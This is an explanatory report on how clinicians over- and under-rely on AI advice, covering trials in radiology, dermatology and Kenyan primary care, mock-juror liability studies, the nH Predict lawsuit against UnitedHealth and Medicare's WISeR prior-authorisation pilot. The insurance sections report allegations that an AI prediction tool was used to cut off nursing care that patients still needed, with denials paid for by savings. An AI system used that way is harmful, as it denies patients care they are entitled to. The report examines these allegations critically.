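| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, gave the wrong category more than half the time. At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on about 62% of the last 40 mammograms and the very experienced on about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given the right category on 70%, so only the very experienced would have done better, by about one percentage point.

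The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. In a clinic, this mistake can lead to further tests for a healthy woman.

Nobody in the experiment read these mammograms without suggestions, so some of the wrong answers may be mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. The experiment also included only five experts.

AI also seems to mislead readers when it misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the cancer less often and for less time. This is a reason to have radiologists read the image before they see the software's marks, as the MASAI trial did.

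### Doctors trained to check a chatbot

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, explains its diagnoses in fluent prose, so its mistakes can look as convincing as its correct statements. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a study by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group at Lahore University of Management Sciences, tested whether training protects doctors from such mistakes. The group recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

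Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, or short written patient cases, and could choose to consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each. Half of the physicians got the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of both groups consulted the recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

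Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of the wrong advice, because both groups had sound advice on three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right only about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong.

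But the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. The gap therefore combines automation bias, in which wrong advice misled some doctors, with the benefit to the others of receiving correct answers they might not have found alone. In a review of this research, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats the evidence that reliance on AI harms doctors' performance as preliminary because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

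A more recent experiment did include doctors without AI. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctor could see them only in a random selection of consultations. The researchers could therefore count how often unaided doctors made the same mistake as the AI.

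In cases that the AI got wrong, doctors who could not see its suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. When doctors could see the suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Even if it is real, most of the doctors who agreed with a wrong suggestion would probably have reached the same answer without it, because the cases that the AI got wrong were hard for people too.

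Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, though the researchers had chosen difficult cases and barred the unaided doctors from looking anything up. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

### Good advice that doctors ignored

The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is easier to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic vignettes. The half who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the half who had only the usual sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

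Doctors with access to a language model that outscored them by 16 points gained almost nothing from it. The trial did not establish that they rejected its answers. They may have asked poor questions, or the scoring may have suited the way a language model writes. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, notes that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory. The confidence interval for the benefit of access ran from −4 to 8 points, so a modest gain is possible.

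Another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 physicians on five cases in which they had to decide what to do for the patient. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), and doctors who had it took about two minutes longer per case.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured under-reliance directly by recording each doctor's opinion before and after the AI's advice. They showed 223 dermatologists images of 24 skin lesions. For each image, the dermatologist moved a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw the AI's rating, and could then move the slider again. The researchers told the dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images. The table counts all 5,352 answers.

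| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right at first | 2,853 | 569 |
| Of these, switched to a wrong answer | 6 | 82 |
| Dermatologist wrong at first | 1,384 | 546 |
| Of these, switched to the right answer | 139 | 3 |

Dermatologists kept their correct diagnoses 86% of the time when the AI was wrong, but corrected their own mistakes only 10% of the time when the AI was right. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, although always following the AI would have been 79% accurate.

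The study probably exaggerates this stubbornness a little. It counted answers near the middle of the slider as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after a correct warning was still marked wrong, though a real patient might then have had a biopsy. The dermatologists also saw only images.

The table also shows why an unaided first answer is useful to researchers. When the AI was wrong, dermatologists ended up with 625 wrong answers, but they had already given 543 of those before they saw any advice. Without a first answer, as in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, researchers cannot separate the errors the advice led to from those doctors would have made anyway.

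Dermatologists who said they trusted the AI more followed more of its correct advice but also gave up more of their own correct answers. More experienced dermatologists did both less often. Simply raising or lowering doctors' trust would therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

Accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice can both be common among the same clinicians. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel. The participants rejected 16% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though on average they reported less trust in the wrong ones.

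### Warnings, explanations and judging first

After the mammography experiment, Thomas Dratsch suggested several safeguards, including showing users how confident the system is and teaching them how it reasons (*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Radiological Society of North America press release, 2023).

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the confidence signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a traffic-light colour. The researchers obtained each rating by averaging the ratings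 of three language models from different families.

The physicians who received the signals scored 7.6 points higher. The 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or about as large as the harm in the research group's earlier trial. It is also unclear from the design whether the reminder or the traffic light caused the improvement.

The traffic light is itself an AI-generated assessment, and it can help only if the other models detect the error. They may detect an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one of the model's own mistakes, since models with similar training may well miss the same errors. A hospital would need to test the traffic light on the model's own mistakes before depending on it.

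*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps doctors find its flaws. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answers, including the mistakes it naturally made, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis without explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

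| Format | GPT-4's accuracy alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, which gives little support for that conclusion. Part of the gain from the reasoning must come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step. One analysis that adjusted for this still found an advantage for the reasoning, but another, which kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, found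 no significant advantage.

The result for the list of five is surprising, because doctors learn to consider alternatives so that they do not settle on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps a list looks so thorough that readers stop searching. But GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format (seven with the list, five with the bare diagnosis and four with the reasoning), so some of the difference in results may come from differences between the cases. Radiologists followed the diagnosis about as often whether or not the explanation was correct, which suggests that many of them were not checking the explanation closely.

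In a study covered by DHInsights, clinicians improved by 17.7% with a language model's explanation and by 25.8% with an AI prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with explanations, which is useful because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can order another test.

None of these experiments randomly assigned doctors to judge before or after seeing the AI's advice, so it is harder to say whether they should commit to their own judgment first. The dermatologists who judged first abandoned a correct opinion only 14% of the time when the AI was wrong, while wrong advice seems to have done far more harm to the radiologists who saw suggestions as they read. But the tasks were very different, and the dermatologists also ignored nine out of ten useful corrections. Judging first probably makes sense when the doctor is at least as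 good as the software. When the software is clearly better, judging first helps only if the doctor looks again when they disagree. Sánchez recommends a similar routine, in which doctors form their own hypotheses, treat the output as one piece of evidence and verify any disagreement. Nobody has yet shown that it improves patient outcomes.

### A trial with real patients in Kenya

All of the experiments so far used test cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, treated 9,691 patients. The researchers randomly gave 52 of the 103 officers an assistant based on GPT-4o. It read the notes as the officer typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red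 meant the model rated a problem with the officer's diagnosis or plan as critical.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, for example when patients came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

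Independent doctors reviewed 2,000 records and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the assistant. I would not put much weight on this, because officers could copy the assistant's text into their notes, which could improve the notes without improving the care.

A panel of experienced family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses to them. The panel rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged 716 of their responses clinically unjustified. It had rated all but 82 of the alerts favourably, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to advice it considered sound.

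A laboratory study could easily miss under-reliance on this scale. Some officers may have had unrecorded reasons for it, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. But in these clinics bad advice was much rarer than good advice that officers did not fully act on, which may be one reason the assistant made so little difference to patients.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

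Doctors also have to consider what would happen if they disagreed with the software and were wrong. Malpractice cases take years and most settle privately, so researchers have studied this question with mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

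In the brain-bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Disagreeing with the AI therefore hurt the radiologist's case much more than agreeing with it helped.

When the researchers told the jurors in the study how often the AI's negative results are wrong, the share who blamed a radiologist for making the same mistake as the AI fell from half to a third. The error rate that judges are asked to consider under *Daubert* can therefore also change a verdict.

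The same team then varied how the radiologist worked in the brain-bleed story. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always missed the bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice, close to the 56% in the earlier experiment without AI. Reading the scan twice roughly cancelled the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, but it takes time, which hospitals often buy such software to save.

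*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected AI advice. The patient has ovarian cancer and gets either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that choice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024.

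| Average rating by US adults | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gives standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gives non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors received ratings 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whichever dose that was. This effect is small, but larger than that of giving the standard dose (0.29 points). Independent court-appointed medical experts have great influence on malpractice cases in Germany, so the researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians. These physicians also gave lower ratings to a doctor who rejected AI advice that matched standard care (5.31 against 6.03).

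None of these studies measured how doctors behave, so nobody knows how much fear of a lawsuit changes their decisions. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the juror studies, believes this fear discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to unnecessary scans and anxiety for patients. The argument is plausible for scans that the AI flags, since a needless follow-up test rarely leads to a lawsuit. It does not explain the Kenyan officers' behaviour, and few of their patients came to serious harm.

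In the juror studies' radiology cases, the AI never raised a false alarm, so the studies don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who acted on one and put a healthy patient through surgery.

### From planted errors to everyday practice

Researchers plant many errors in these studies because, if only one answer in a hundred were wrong, they would need a huge number of cases to measure the errors' effect. As a result, the advice was much worse than clinicians would normally accept.

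| Study | Source of the errors | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | Planted | 52% |
| Qazi's 2025 trial, flawed-advice group | Planted | 50% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, last 40 mammograms | Planted | 30% |
| Küper and colleagues | Planted | 21% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4's own | 20–35% |
| Agweyu and colleagues, red alerts | GPT-4o's own | 4% |

How often an AI is wrong affects whether accepting its bad advice or rejecting its good advice matters more. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. Because 52% of the recommendations were wrong, they accepted about 26 bad recommendations and rejected about 8 good ones in every 100. If only 4% had been wrong, as with the Kenyan red alerts, clinicians responding the same way would have accepted about 2 bad recommendations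 and rejected about 16 good ones. Their decisions would be right more often than poor advice (66% against 48%) but less often than very good advice.

Counting mistakes this way ignores how much harm each one does. Rejecting good advice may do no harm if the doctor's own plan was also reasonable, while accepting a wrong diagnosis of a stroke could be fatal. Still, as models improve, doctors will reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, so hospitals that worry only about automation bias will overlook the more common mistake.

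Clinicians who have seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row are likely to check the next one less carefully. Choudhury and colleagues found a hint of this, as people who trusted one recommendation tended to trust the next one more. If so, experiments full of errors underestimate how often clinicians would miss a rare error, even though they overestimate the total number of errors missed.

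A model's own errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones. A researcher can plant a mistake in an easy case that any attentive doctor would get right, but a good model fails mostly on difficult cases, where doctors often make the same mistake unaided, as the Spanish consultations showed. The share of planted errors a doctor catches is therefore a better measure of attention than of how many of a model's real errors the doctor would stop.

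The newest model in any of these trials was ChatGPT-5.1, and the Kenyan trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for that time and expect newer versions to do better. If the advice improves, ignoring it would do more harm, but these trials cannot show whether doctors will come to rely on it more.

Long use of AI may also weaken doctors' own skills. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, experiments on doctors who trained without AI will overstate how well the next generation can catch AI's mistakes.

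## Insurers' predictions against the treating doctor's judgment

The Kenyan clinical officers could ignore a red alert, but patients have less freedom when the prediction comes from the company that pays for their care. A program called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Several patients and bereaved families say UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off care that patients still needed.

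The patients in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, all had Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, the company paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

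### What the tool estimates and who sees it

The newsletter says nH Predict compares each new patient with a database of about six million others. For a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, it estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy they will get and how likely they are to return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went afterwards. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says the facility, the patient, the family and naviHealth's care coordinators can all see this information.

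About 1,500 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients already in a facility. They can approve more days but cannot refuse them. A coordinator who cannot establish that a stay is still medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physician medical directors. UnitedHealth says that only these physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each individual without relying on nH Predict. It says the tool helps people plan for discharge, for example by arranging care at home in time.

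According to the same filing, however, coordinators use the estimate to help decide when to review whether a stay is still necessary, though they have the final say on the schedule. The estimate can therefore affect when a patient is reviewed even if the physician never sees it. Patients with short estimates may face earlier reviews, and so more chances of losing coverage, than equally ill patients with long ones.

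The plaintiffs allege far more than this, saying the company used nH Predict in place of physicians. The newsletter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. A coordinator under that target would have had a strong reason to refer patients as soon as their projected days ran out, whatever the treating doctor thought.

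Comparing denial dates with the projected dates would not show how much the estimate influenced the denials, because an accurate forecast would also fall close to the day when patients stopped needing care. A better test, modeled on the experiments on doctors, would hide the estimate for a random half of patients. If denials came at the same rate and time in both halves, the result would support UnitedHealth's account. European courts have faced a similar question about when a score is in effect the decision.

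### What the court has to decide

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's policy documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court will examine whether the company kept that promise.

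A verdict could therefore establish who made the decisions without establishing how many were wrong. One of the plaintiffs' main theories of damages also does not depend on how many were wrong. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they were promised a review that they did not get, which could be true even of a member whose denial was medically correct. As an alternative, the plaintiffs propose compensation for the breaches themselves.

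Since then the parties have mostly fought over documents. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to gain from it, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also hand over records of staff incentives and of its internal AI review board. But it may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, so the plaintiffs' experts probably won't be able to rerun the tool on old cases.

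The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing helps the plaintiffs, but the insurer began using naviHealth's reviewers and software at the same time, so the rise does not show which caused it.

On September 1, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages if doing so would mean second-guessing a price approved by a regulator. The court also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. At that point it had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether UnitedHealth had broken its promise.

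### Nine in ten appeals

The best-known figure in the case, a "90% error rate", comes from the complaint. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 denials were appealed and 18 of those were reversed, and assume for now that every appeal reached the right answer. Then 18 denials were wrong and 2 were right, but nobody has checked the other 9,980. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked denials were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

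Narrowing that range requires knowing who appeals, because patients who appeal differ from those who don't. A family with a strong case and a supportive doctor is more likely to try, so appealed denials are more likely to be wrong than the average denial. Selection can also work the other way. The sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, especially since the insurer can give as little as two days' notice before coverage ends.

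The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds that an appealed denial was wrong = odds that any denial was wrong × (appeal rate among wrong denials ÷ appeal rate among right denials)

With 18 reversals out of 20, the left-hand side is 9 to 1. The answer then depends on a ratio that nobody has measured.

| How likely wrongly denied patients were to appeal, compared with rightly denied ones | Share of all denials that were wrong |
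|---|---|
| Half as likely | 95% |
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 9 times as likely | 50% |
| 81 times as likely | 10% |
| About 5,000 times as likely | 0.2% |

The "90% error rate" is correct only if both groups were equally likely to appeal.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), provides better data on appeals. It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Of every 1,000 denials, 171 were reversed on appeal, 9 were upheld, and 820 were never appealed. If the reversed denials were errors, at least 17% of all denials were wrong, which is a far more useful lower limit than 0.2%, though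 the upper limit is still 99%.

NaviHealth denied 14% of the admission requests it handled, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures, which commentators cite alongside the Lokken case, are poor evidence about nH Predict because they concern admission, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying partway through a stay. UnitedHealth also says its coordinators have not used the tool for admission requests since May 2023. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation. The company says it does not use nH Predict in either setting, which the court accepted for the purpose of the document dispute, so naviHealth's denial rates can evidently be high without the tool.

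Reversal rates were also high before UnitedHealth began using the prediction tool. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2018) reported that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 75% of their own appealed denials between 2014 and 2016.

A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. The appeal may include a document that the first reviewer never had, or the insurer may find it cheaper to concede. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's. An insurer that concedes almost every appeal is not using appeals to separate good denials from bad ones. Insurers reversed a smaller share of denials for other types of care. Healthcare Dive reports that they reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals.

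Still, the figures support a serious criticism, whatever the error rate. If nearly everyone who appeals gets the care and most people don't appeal, willingness to appeal has a large influence on who gets care. Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, said the inspector general had ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. That variation may justify checking requests, but it does not explain why so few denials are upheld on appeal.

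### How to measure the error rate

To find out how often the insurer wrongly denied care, physicians who do not work for it should decide a random sample of all its denials again, including those that nobody appealed. They should see the record as it stood on the day of the denial, without the insurer's decision, the nH Predict estimate or the result of any appeal. Mixing in some approvals would keep reviewers from guessing the original answer and show how often the insurer paid for care that Medicare does not cover.

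A random sample of 400 denials would give the error rate to within about five percentage points. At least two physicians should judge each case independently, because the correct decision is a matter of judgment that no medical test can settle. If the physicians often disagree, some of the insurer's apparent errors are borderline cases.

For a 2022 report, the inspector general's reviewers examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from June 2019 and found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The reviewers knew every request had been denied, but the sample was not limited to denials that had been appealed.

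The 13% figure is far below the 75% reversal rate from a few years earlier. For both to describe the same denials, wrongly denied patients would have to be about twenty times as likely to appeal as rightly denied ones. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that many reversals came from new documents or from insurers giving in.

### An average stay and one patient's need

Even if nH Predict estimated lengths of stay accurately, its estimates would not settle whether Medicare covers a particular patient's stay in a nursing facility. The statute covers the stay if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient in such a facility. That depends on the patient's condition on a particular day, to which the length of other people's stays is only indirectly relevant.

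In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with similar fractures, thirty need 10 days of care, forty need 17 and thirty need 24. A tool that predicts 17 days for every patient gets the group's average exactly right, but if the insurer stops paying on day 17, thirty patients lose a week of care that they need. In the language of *Daubert*, the prediction does not fit the question of how long a particular patient needs care.

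The estimate is reasonable for planning. A family that expects about 17 days can order a ramp or hospital bed early, and loses little if the patient comes home a week later. A good forecast can also help a reviewer notice a patient who is staying unusually long. In both cases, someone still has to examine the patient before anything irreversible happens.

Length of stay is also flawed training data, since it records when patients left, not when they stopped needing care. Some went home because their insurance ended. If the insurer in the example cuts everyone off at day 17, the average stay falls to about 15 days, and a tool later trained on those records will predict 15. Checking the predictions against actual stays would not reveal the problem, because the insurer's own decisions would be making them match. A target of keeping stays within 1% of the projection would have the same effect.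 The sepsis alarm had a similar flaw, since some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors' orders.

### Who must decide

Medicare's rules already separate an insurer's prediction from the coverage decision. Since 2024, a federal regulation has required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it.

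In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, published guidance on tools like nH Predict. Insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone. They must first reassess the patient and find that he or she no longer meets the criteria.

California's SB 1120, the first prominent state law on the subject, took effect in January 2025. Under the law, an AI tool that an insurer uses to review care must account for the patient's clinical circumstances and cannot rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional can decide that care is not medically necessary. Insurers must also review the tool's performance periodically and open it to inspection.

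Other states followed in 2025, with differences that could matter in court:

- Texas bars companies that review care from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly".
- Nebraska bars them from using AI as the sole basis for a denial on grounds of medical necessity.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review such a denial personally and to exercise independent judgment.
- Maryland adopted a law similar to California's.

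A physician who read an nH Predict estimate and then denied care would probably satisfy Nebraska's wording, but under the Texas wording it would be open to dispute whether the tool had partly made the decision. These laws would have done little for Lokken, however, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

None of these laws sets an error rate that a tool or a reviewer must meet. They mostly specify who makes the decision, not how carefully that person must review the claim. A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If the allegation is true, doctors made all of those decisions but examined almost none of the claims. In October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a court to certify a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna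 Auto Denials Suit*).

### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely asks doctors to get approval in advance. Since January 2026, under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), it has asked for this approval for certain outpatient services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies use AI to help review requests for services such as steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

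The software can approve a request, but a human clinician must review every refusal. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* think this safeguard is too weak because busy clinicians will defer to the AI. The experiments on doctors make the worry reasonable, though they also found that doctors often disagreed with AI when they shouldn't have. It is also unclear how much the AI matters, since an unnamed engineer told Think Global Health that it works much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades.

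The reviewers also have a financial interest in the result, because CMS pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that the share is up to 25%, and that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

CMS built in several checks against that incentive. CMS says it audits the companies to verify that their decisions match Medicare's criteria, and it pays them only once per patient for a given service, however many times a doctor resubmits the request. According to a Q&A posted by Warren County, New Jersey, poor audit results reduce a company's pay, and a high rate of inaccurate decisions can end its contract. A company also loses its fee when a patient wins an appeal, but this check will be weak if few patients appeal.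 The audits could be a strong check if CMS draws refusals at random and its auditors judge them without seeing the company's decision.

The results so far mostly concern delays and volume. Letters from CMS to four of the six companies, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained by suing, describe a chaotic first three months. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all. CMS also questioned the pattern of denials at Virtix Health, the Washington company. In a survey that April, 16 Washington hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

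Virtix Health says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that its average turnaround fell from almost nine days to half a day by the eleventh week, and that most refusals come from incomplete paperwork. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out that CMS's action against Virtix concerned the company's operations, not the accuracy of its AI.

In Texas, the one state with an available approval rate, reviewers approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. These figures come from a Washington Post analysis that AASM, a sleep medicine association, cites from EFF's lawsuit. The national comparison is unfair to the pilot because CMS chose services it already suspected of waste. The increase from 62% to 84% is more informative because it suggests that the first pass held up many requests that deserved approval, and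 that people corrected at least some of those mistakes.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effect in October 2026. To remove national trends, they compared the change in use of these services in the six states with the change in the rest of the country over the same period. From January to June, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Unlike denial statistics, these figures also reflect patients whose doctors gave up on authorization or never requested it. But Neprash said the study cannot yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

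Answering that would require the same blind review of random cases, plus follow-up of patients who went without treatment. Members of Congress asked CMS to say by July 15 when it would publish the first audit. At the time of their letter, TELCOR, a billing software company, reported that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot.

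## Risk scores before judges and lenders

Insurers sued over predictive software say it only informs decisions that physicians make. Criminal courts have made a similar distinction for scores that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In the best-known American ruling, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such a score but not to let it determine the sentence.

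### Eric Loomis's sentence

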